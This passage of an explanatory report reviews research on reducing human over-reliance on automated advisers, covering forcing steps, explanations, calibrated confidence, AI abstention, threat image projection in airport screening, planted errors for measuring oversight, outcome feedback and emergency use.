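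de Jong points out that employers often buy AI to speed up work and may measure staff by how much they get through. If a competing product gives the same advice without the extra step, a company has an obvious reason to switch. Users may want to switch too. All three of Bo and colleagues' designs made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them think it less accurate.

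People may also get used to a prompt and answer it without thinking, as they do with repeated computer security warnings. Most experiments are too short to detect this. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and the one by Bo and colleagues took about 10, but someone who uses an adviser at work might see the same prompt thousands of times. De Jong also suggests that people who reflect only when software prompts them might lose the habit of reflecting on their own.

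Some people will look for the quickest way through a task from the start. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, no answer to a prompt counted as wrong, so a participant could pick any option and move on. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for mostly choosing to remove ingredients that weren't in the picture. Excluding them is a reasonable way to clean up data, but people who click without looking are the ones who most need a forcing step. Their results may therefore overstate how well forcing would work in an office.

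Hullman suggests using forcing as a baseline for more elaborate methods, even if its effect turns out to be modest. If a new kind of explanation reduces errors no more than a simple interruption does, its benefit may come from getting people to pay attention rather than from its content.

### Saving the extra step for risky cases

Designers could avoid much of this burden by adding *selective friction*, an extra step that appears only where an error is likely or would do serious harm. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it would substantially improve the decision. The model's inputs could include the AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys thinking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends extra clicks or disclaimers at critical decision points.

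Limiting a forcing step to the cases where errors are concentrated can turn a net loss into a net saving. Suppose the step takes $1 of the invoice clerk's time and raises the share of errors she catches by 16 percentage points, the same as the fall in over-reliance in the meal experiment. With the same error pattern and losses as before, using the step on all 10,000 invoices would cost $10,000 and save $8,000. Using it only on the 500 in foreign currencies, where 60 of the 100 errors occur, would cost $500 and save $4,800. The narrower use would also give her fewer chances to reject good advice.

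There is much less direct evidence. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested friction with people who could consult a language model while answering questions on several topics. One example is a button placed between users and the model that reminds them how their own expertise compares with the model's. The friction changed people's behaviour, but Collins and colleagues warn that it may have unintended effects. Changing how often people consult a model does not necessarily improve their answers.

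Kokje and colleagues' last experiment offers an indirect test, because participants took a second look only when they disagreed with the AI, which happened on about 15% of pairs. The AI was wrong on 36% of these, compared with 7.5% of all pairs, so disagreement was a good sign of a possible error. But a quarter of the AI's errors got no second look, because participants had made the same mistakes. After the second look, participants were right on about 68% of the disputed pairs, compared with the 64% they would have scored by accepting the AI's verdict on all of them. The method also saves less effort than it seems to, since users have to judge every case themselves before the software can detect a disagreement.

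Software could instead prompt users when the AI is uncertain, which would spare them that work but miss any errors the AI makes confidently. Users might also come to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that the advice is safe, much as Skitka's students relied on their aid to announce every event. None of these experiments compared friction on risky cases with the same amount of friction on randomly chosen ones, so they don't show whether targeting helps.

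## Explanations, evidence and confidence displays

Forcing steps make people re-examine a case without giving them new information. A designer can instead show the adviser's reasons, the evidence it used or a confidence score alongside the advice. Designers usually hope that people who see the reasons will notice when they are bad. If the invoice clerk's screen gives "total matches the purchase order" as the reason for paying, she can open the order and see that the totals differ.

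### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

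Researchers recruited 1,626 people online for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered law school admission questions with an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlights of the words in a review that most supported the AI's answer or a short written argument for its answer to an admission question.

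The explanations did not improve overall accuracy. People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the reviews, explanations written by one of the researchers worked no better than automatic ones, though participants found the researcher's explanations more useful.

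Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and came to rely on the AI less.

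When asked how they had used the AI's help, 42% of participants who saw explanations mentioned them, but only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said they used the highlighting to skim the review faster.

The law questions show why an argument can persuade without informing. One of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for the right ones, so participants could not judge an answer by whether it came with a sensible argument. To spot a wrong answer from its argument, they had to find a flaw, which could take as much thought as answering the question themselves.

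### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations have failed to reduce over-reliance in many experiments because they saved people no effort. A user can accept the advice, do the task alone, or check the advice with the help of the explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but gives a wrong answer whenever the adviser is wrong. People will check only if that takes much less effort than doing the task alone and a right answer is worth the effort to them. An explanation saves no effort in judging a beer review, which is already easy, or in answering a law school question, where the explanation is about as hard to assess as the question itself.

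A good explanation lowers c, the cost of a check in the earlier cost rule. The clerk's check cost $4 and just broke even when the adviser was 99% reliable. If her screen showed the invoice total beside the matching line of the purchase order, and this cut the cost to $1, checking would pay until the adviser was 99.75% reliable. A written assurance that the two agree would leave the cost at $4.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

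| Change | Effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit |
|---|---|
| Medium maze (25 × 25) instead of small (10 × 10), no route shown | More often |
| Highlighted route added, small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added, large maze (50 × 50) | Less often |
| Written turns instead of a highlighted route, medium or large maze | More often |
| Highlighted route that turned blue after crossing a wall, large maze | Never |
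| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct large maze | Less often |

The finding that people never accepted a wrong answer comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong answers. Those 45 decisions are enough to rule out only error rates above about 6%. The highlighted route also raised overall accuracy in large mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice.

In the last experiment, people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept fewer credits to see its route as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written turns, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, so they seem to know which explanations save them work.

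Contrary to one of the theory's predictions, highlighting did not clearly help in medium mazes. The theory also doesn't fully explain why some of Bansal and colleagues' explanations made people accept more wrong advice. If those explanations had only failed to save effort, acceptance of wrong advice should have stayed about the same, as it did with the written turns. Arguments and highlighted words may also have a persuasive effect that a list of turns lacks.

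A maze is also an unusually favourable case for explanations. The route is a complete proof that the exit is right, and anyone can see where it crosses a wall. Every participant had practised with the AI and learned whether their answers were right, so they had a chance to discover that it could fail. In Stanford HAI's news article about the research, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says "Maybe we need to build some" about explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself.

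Useful explanations may not be possible for most tasks. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A program that gives a factor of a large number can show the multiplication for the user to check. A program that predicts that a patient will return to hospital within a month can list the patient's age and past admissions, but the list would look much the same if the prediction were wrong.

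Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. If the user can't verify a prediction and the program has the better record, accepting the prediction may be a sound strategy even if it turns out to be wrong. An explanation that makes such a user feel able to judge the case could then lead to either too much reliance or too little.

### Confidence figures

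A confidence figure can show people which answers are most worth checking, though it doesn't help them verify those answers. Suppose an adviser is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It shows 95% confidence in 800 cases, of which it gets 40 wrong, and 70% confidence in the other 200, of which it gets 60 wrong. Someone who checks only the low-confidence cases examines a fifth of the total and could catch up to 60% of the errors.

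This works because the adviser is *calibrated*, meaning it is right in about 95% of the cases where it shows 95% and about 70% of those where it shows 70%. If it assigned the two figures at random, the same 200 checks would cover only about 20 of the 100 errors, and the user would feel safe about the other 80.

Many AI systems need their confidence figures corrected before users see them. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews was accurate but poorly calibrated, so they adjusted its confidence using cases with known answers. In their sample of 50 reviews of each product, seven of the model's eight errors then fell in the less confident half. That makes the figure a useful guide, but a user who checked only low-confidence cases would have missed the eighth error, which had a high confidence figure.

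People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. But no group saw the recommendation without the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the figure. About 22% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the figure, and some had a fixed threshold, usually between 80% and 100%, above which they trusted the AI.

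Bansal and colleagues also tried changing the explanation according to the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, the screen showed the case for both its first and second choices. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, since doubting an answer helps only if the person then finds a better one.

People follow confidence figures even when the figures carry no information. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The AI was wrong on half of them, and the researchers chose claims so that it was no more likely to be right when it showed high certainty. Participants used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They could not have known that the figure was useless, so following it was a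 reasonable response to a misleading display.

### Worded uncertainty

Chatbots express doubt more often in words than in numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

| Phrase before the answer | Answers people relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
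| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The difference between the first two phrases and the last is far too large to be chance, and it shows that wording strongly affects reliance, but not that it makes reliance more appropriate. A system that began every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" would nearly eliminate over-reliance, but would also make its correct answers useless.

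In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that was closer to ordinary use, people looked up medical questions with an AI search engine. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." in the answers reduced over-reliance. However, Warren and colleagues note that only about 7% of participants clicked on the sources. Participants mostly took the phrase as a reason to doubt the answer rather than to check it.

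Confidence expressed in words has to match the system's actual chance of being right, just as a percentage does. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which adjusting a language model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate users thought it was and how accurate it was.

### Advisers that decline to answer

An adviser can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. If the adviser in the calibration example declined the 200 cases where it was only 70% confident, its remaining advice would be 95% reliable. Users would receive 40 wrong answers instead of 100, but would have to decide 200 cases alone. Whether they benefit depends mainly on getting more than 140 of those cases right, the number the adviser would have got right.

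The effect of withholding advice also depends on how people treat the advice they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants answered first, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six questions, and the instructions described this as a policy of advising only when its input would be beneficial. On the last two questions, both groups received good advice that differed from their first answer.

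Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53% switched to the AI's advice if it had sometimes declined to advise, and 38% if it had always advised. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of declining differed significantly between the two groups.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, because confident users had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. These users did report less burden, but in the statistical analysis this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that the always-advising AI annoyed users. In place of the two abstentions, it recommended switching to a particular good option even if the user had already chosen one just as good. The researchers looked for signs that these disagreements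 put people off and found none.

The AI in this experiment never gave wrong advice, and it abstained at random. The result is therefore evidence about under-reliance, and it is encouraging for settings where experts ignore sound advice. With a fallible adviser, the same increase in acceptance could mean that experts also accept more of the confident errors that remain.

### Showing how the adviser reached its verdict

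An adviser that combines several kinds of data could also show the verdict it reaches from each kind alone. In the used-car experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI gave three verdicts on each car, one based on the photographs, one on the specifications and one on both. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. Half of each group also read explanations.

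The combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Across all groups, participants rejected it in 30.5% of cases: 20.8% where it was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 28% of right verdicts (20.8 ÷ 75) and 39% of wrong ones (9.7 ÷ 25), which is only slightly better than choosing at random which verdicts to reject.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
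|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.30 |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.23 |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.32 |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The richest display produced the most correct decisions, but mainly because participants accepted more advice, both right and wrong. The differences in d′ (how well participants told right advice from wrong), calculated here from the acceptance rates, are no larger than chance would produce. Per 100 cars, participants accepted about seven more right recommendations and two more wrong ones with the richest display than with the plainest. The richest display would therefore do net harm if accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If participants had accepted all the advice, 75% of their decisions would have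 been correct, more than with any of the displays.

The researchers expected people to become more careful when they saw the photographs and specifications point to different verdicts, but seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. When people saw that the two agreed, they accepted 80% of right advice instead of 71%, and 75% of wrong advice instead of 62.5%. The researchers had selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed.

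In a real system, agreement between the two verdicts might well be a sign of accuracy, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them it wasn't one here. But both verdicts came from the same language model, so an error about car prices could affect them equally. People who see two verdicts on a screen can easily overestimate how independent the verdicts are. The finding is also based on eight cars with wrong advice in each category, so other cars might give a different result.

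### Showing the evidence

None of these displays added information about the car, since participants could already see its photographs and specifications. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third had only the verdict and a certainty figure. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

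Participants relied on 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, roughly three times the figure for used cars. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Nearly everyone consulted the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. They said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

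In the study, explanations added little to people's judgement when the evidence was one click away. The study cannot show whether the evidence accounts for the higher d′, because every group had it. The tasks also differ, and "do more research" is an easier choice than declaring the AI wrong.

Explanations may have replaced some checking. Without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. The reduced checking didn't measurably increase over-reliance, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents, which made misreadings easier to spot. With longer documents, a misleading selection of quotations could be much harder to notice.

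The two documents were short, which made the evidence unusually easy to use. In an earlier trial version, participants judged the claims themselves, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. For them, checking the AI took the same work as doing the task. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. If an adviser summarises 400 pages of contracts, users can't check it this way unless it points them to the right page.

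### Cheaper checks and borrowed authority

Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make it feel complete. But a source can also make an answer seem authoritative when nobody verifies it. In an experiment with factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources. Yet, according to Warren and colleagues, participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The experimenters had picked accurate sources, so the sources' names alone may have helped people judge the answers. Sources invented by a language model would instead mislead people, as they misled the lawyers who cited fabricated cases in court filings.

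A designer can test a display by asking how it would change if the advice were wrong. A highlighted route through a maze would cross a wall, and a quoted passage would fail to support the claim. Users who look can see these errors, so such displays make advice easier to check. A calibrated confidence figure would tend to be lower, which helps people decide where to look but can't show whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. A fluent argument might read just as well, and two verdicts from the same model might still agree. A clerk shown the purchase order beside the invoice would see a different total, but a green tick labelled "checked against purchase order" could look the same.

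## Planted test cases and feedback during use

An organisation can plant extra errors in the daily work so that the person checking the adviser's recommendations sees errors more often. For example, an invoice clerk's manager could mix a few wrong recommendations in with the real ones, and the software could tell the clerk after each planted error whether she had caught it. Better displays and forcing steps leave errors as rare as before. Practice with failures also exposes the clerk to more errors, but only during training, while planting continues for as long as she uses the adviser.

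Planting errors in an automated adviser's output could help because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Making them more frequent should therefore make them easier to catch. A clerk who checks the output would also learn at once about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. If her manager sees how many planted errors she catches, she has a personal reason to check, whereas only the firm loses money when she misses a real error.

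### Fictional weapons in real luggage

The most developed example is *threat image projection*, which shows airport security screeners weapons they would otherwise almost never see. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item is fictional. If it is, she examines the image again with the item removed. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The system also records the fictional items she misses and notifies her.

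Regulations in many countries require threat image projection (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to remarks the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar operators and factory inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where the system put fictional items into 2.9% of cabin bags. The average screener encountered 345 of these items every six months, which implies about 12,000 bags screened in that time.

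### Whether plants help people find real threats

In 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a concentrated version of this idea on 125 newly trained US screeners, who searched five sets of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in every set except the fourth, where half did and screeners received feedback. Screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

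Practice may explain part of the gain, because screeners had already completed four sets before the last one. They had also become more willing to call a bag dangerous. Wolfe's group had seen the same side effect in the laboratory when they tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

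Spreading out the planted cases may avoid this problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Of the 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. Some students also saw 50 planted displays scattered among these, each with a T and followed by feedback. Others saw 50 planted displays in a single block midway through, half of them with a T. Both methods improved detection on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

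In further experiments, students searched for a T or an O. When all the planted cases contained the same letter, students found more of the real targets with that letter but no more of the others. In another version, 80% of the planted cases contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the rarer letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant.

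Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items that resembled the more common plant but did not examine more items before giving up, which may explain why the benefit was so narrow. Even without feedback, plants improved detection of the letter that appeared in most of them.

Airports may get a smaller benefit, because planted targets were far more common in these experiments than they are in airport screening. In the experiment with scattered Ts, a quarter of all displays contained a target once the plants were included, a rate that would cause very long queues at an airport.

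Little direct evidence shows that projection improves the detection of real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with airports that did not. But airports that adopt a new system may also differ in training or staffing. Performance data from US airports are classified, so outside researchers cannot use them to settle the question.

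Buser and colleagues examined whether projection measures a screener's skill by comparing results on 1.2 million projected items with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items. Those with a projection score one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding one, which would raise a typical screener's chance from 79% to about 85%. Screeners who are good at finding projected items are therefore better at finding real ones, but this doesn't show that projection improved their skill, because all of them worked with it and there was no comparison group.

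A less encouraging medical comparison, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), reports that planted cases did not improve cancer detection beyond what a second reader achieves. Planted cases could still be useful where a second reader is too expensive, but this result gives clinics with two readers no reason to replace one with them.

### When the adviser's error is the plant

Many airports now have automated advisers that mark possible explosives on X-ray images. Planting a fictional weapon in an image tests whether a screener searches the bag, but not how she responds when the adviser is wrong.

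Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners with a simulated detector of this kind and analysed the results of 99. The detector marked 48 of 64 bombs correctly and gave 32 wrong alarms. For one group, the wrong alarms were all on harmless bags; for another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image; and a third group got half of each.

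Screeners missed about 8 percentage points more knives in the group whose detector sometimes marked the wrong place. Only half of the knives in that group had a misplaced mark, so if the marks caused the whole difference, they lowered detection by about 16 points on those bags. Bomb detection was 90–93% and did not differ significantly between groups.

Screeners recognised most of the wrong alarms but still missed more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked area. Rejecting wrong advice is therefore not always enough, because the advice may already have drawn attention away from the real problem.

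Because 40% of this detector's alarms were wrong, screeners had little reason to trust it blindly. The experiment also did not test whether planting such errors in live work helps. It does identify an error worth planting, which could be done, for instance, by projecting an image of a knife into one corner of a bag and a false alarm into another.

Planting an adviser's error is harder than planting a weapon, because someone has to establish the right answer. When projection software inserts a gun into an image, the right answer is already known. A manager who wants to plant a wrong recommendation about an invoice needs an invoice whose correct treatment is certain, such as one that auditors have already examined.

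Planted errors also make the adviser look worse than it is. Suppose a manager adds 300 wrong recommendations to 10,000 from an adviser that is 99% reliable. The clerk sees 400 errors in 10,300 cases, or 3.9%. As with failures in training, this could make her check more carefully or reject more good advice. Labelling each planted error after she responds would let her judge the adviser only by its real errors.

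Planted test cases also need to cover each kind of failure. The benefit that Becker and colleagues found was about as narrow as the effect of training in Berlin, so planted wrong recommendations may not help the clerk notice missing alerts.

This narrowness could be useful if errors are concentrated in known places. In the earlier example, checks were worthwhile only for the 500 invoices in foreign currencies. Planting fifteen errors among these would cost another $60 of the clerk's time. If people look first at whatever resembles the planted errors, planting them only in foreign-currency invoices might also steer her attention to those invoices.

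### What airports have solved

Planted test cases that look artificial can train people to notice the wrong thing. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports flaws in about one projected image in six. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In a test with 83 screeners, only the odd angles made items measurably easier to find. Without them, the estimated share of projected items that screeners miss would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

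Airports can therefore largely solve this problem, especially if they project items into moderately full bags. About 45% of images of loose items in trays had flaws, compared with 7% of images of bags. But projected items may still be too easy to spot, since screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied found a larger share of projected items than of real items in covert tests.

Realistic adviser errors are harder to produce. The wrong recommendations a manager invents may not resemble the software's actual mistakes. Reusing the software's past errors would be more realistic, but only those that somebody caught are available, so the test cases would leave out errors that fool everyone.

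People may also learn to recognise individual planted cases. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, recommends regular replacement for this reason. Replacement may not have been enough, because the share of projected items that screeners found rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned the images.

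When screeners encounter threats only as projections, they may misread the feedback they get after pressing the button. Learning that an item isn't fictional should make a screener more worried, but Buser and colleagues warn that she may take the message to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests with real objects alongside projection, because these tests counter the habit.

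The time that plants take is a smaller problem when they appear in 2.9% of bags, although screeners have to examine each of those bags twice. Plants may also slow the rest of the work. In a study by Becker and colleagues, students took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display contained no target when the experiment included plants or a burst.

Acting on a planted image can be much more disruptive. In 2002 a screener in Los Angeles took a projected image of a gun for a real one. Officials partly evacuated two terminals and 15 flights were late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed*. In 2006 a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. The software did not respond, AviationPros reported, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. At least 120 flights were affected,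 according to the Los Angeles Times' *A 'Suspicious Image' Disrupts Atlanta Airport*.

Projection now has a sound procedure for preventing this. The system identifies the planted image before anyone acts, and the screener then looks at the real bag. The procedure depends on the software working, as the Atlanta incident shows. Even so, both incidents caused delays but no injuries, because a fictional weapon makes people too cautious.

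A planted error in advice can cause harm, because a nurse who accepts a wrong dose might give it to a patient. Software would have to intercept every planted error that a user accepts before it had any effect. This is simple for an invoice that the firm won't pay until evening, but much harder when the user acts on the advice directly. Airport practice offers no solution, because a screener who misses a fictional gun lets nothing dangerous through.

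### Using planted errors to measure oversight

An organisation can also plant errors just to find out whether its reviewers are checking the output. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews an AI system's output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. They propose measuring what share of planted errors reviewers detect, how long reviews take and how often reviewers override the system.

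If reviewers approve 99% of recommendations, the adviser may be right 99% of the time, or the reviewers may be approving recommendations without reading them. Measuring how many planted errors they catch would distinguish between the two. Kasneci and Kasneci propose this but have not tested it.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, needed about 214 on average. If 3% of cases are planted, a reviewer has to check over 3,000 cases to meet 100 planted ones. An organisation that only wants to know how well a whole department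 is checking can pool its reviewers' results and get an answer much sooner.

A catch rate also doesn't measure under-reliance, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would score 100%. The organisation should therefore also measure how often reviewers reject advice it knows is right. The projection system at the European airport had the same gap, since it recorded hits and misses but not individual false alarms. Some other projection systems show complete prepared images, including images of harmless bags, so they can measure both hits and false alarms.

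With enough planted test cases, an organisation can test its own working rules. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time at the X-ray screen. In a four-month field study, Buser let 22 screeners work for up to an hour and used projected items to measure their detection rate. The rate fell over a session only when screeners were examining many bags per minute.

### Telling users how their decisions turned out

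Planted test cases are one way to give people *outcome feedback*, meaning the correct answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have neglected this feedback. They reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only 10 gave outcome feedback in any condition, and participants typically made just 30 decisions, with no practice beforehand.

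Berger and colleagues measured how far the person and the AI together did better or worse than whichever was better alone, in standard deviations.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.94) in studies with explanations, but there was no evidence that it made a difference in studies without them. This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. Without feedback, an explanation may only make the advice more persuasive.

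None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues describe the overall evidence as tentative. They measured joint performance rather than over-reliance, so the improvement could have come from people accepting more good advice.

Feedback on real cases alone would do little for users of a very reliable adviser. With a 99% reliable adviser, someone who makes 30 decisions has only a 26% chance of meeting an error. Most of the feedback would confirm that the advice was right and might encourage the user to check less. In many jobs, users also learn the correct answer late or never. Planted errors solve both problems because they guarantee some failures and their correct answers are known in advance.

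### Giving the task back for a while

A designer can also interrupt the routine without planting test cases, by briefly returning the task to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to watch for faults the system missed.

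In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures took over. A control group left the system running throughout. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups with a manual period caught significantly more during the remaining 40 minutes of automation than they had before it.

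This method puts no false information into live work, so nobody can act on a planted case by mistake. It also keeps people in practice at the task. However, they lose the system's help during the manual period, which matters most where the system is much more accurate than they are. The experiment studied failures to notice a fault, so it is weaker evidence that an hour of unaided work would help the invoice clerk reject a wrong recommendation.

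Returning the task only to people who need it would reduce the burden, but it requires identifying them first. An experimenter knows about every failure in a simulator and can count the ones each person misses. Many failures at work stay hidden, so planted errors may be the only practical way to count each person's misses there.

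## Use in emergencies

Most methods for reducing over-reliance assume that users have time to check the advice, evidence that does not come from the adviser, and feedback on how their decisions turn out. An invoice clerk can have all three, because she can put a doubtful invoice aside, phone the supplier and find out the next week whether she was right to doubt it, but an emergency can take away any of them.

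People escaping a fire have little time, but anyone who sees the exit signs can use them to check an automated adviser's directions. An emergency dispatcher is also short of time and may have no independent evidence, because any software advising on the call works from the same audio. A nurse monitoring patients may have several minutes and plenty of readings. Feedback is usually scarce, since few people go through a second fire and a dispatcher may never learn what was wrong with the caller.

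| Method | What happens to it in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Practice with failures | Trainers can give the feedback beforehand, but trainees still need evidence they can check quickly |
| Warnings and lessons | Users have to remember them under stress |
| Forcing steps | Every delay may do harm |
| Explanations and evidence | Users can take in only what they can read at a glance |
| Planted test cases | Possible in drills and perhaps in routine calls, but not in a real fire |

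The earlier rule for when to check advice still applies, but it must now count the harm done by the delay. Suppose that going the wrong way in a fire raises a person's risk of death by 20 percentage points, and that a ten-second look around catches 80% of wrong directions. If the delay adds half a point to the risk, looking around lowers the overall risk when the directions are wrong more than about 3% of the time. If the fire spreads faster and the delay adds 3 points, looking around helps only when they are wrong more than about 19% of the time. Someone who follows directions without checking may therefore be making the best choice available.

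### A robot guide in a smoke-filled building

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported staging a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students and did not know the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and led each volunteer to a conference room.

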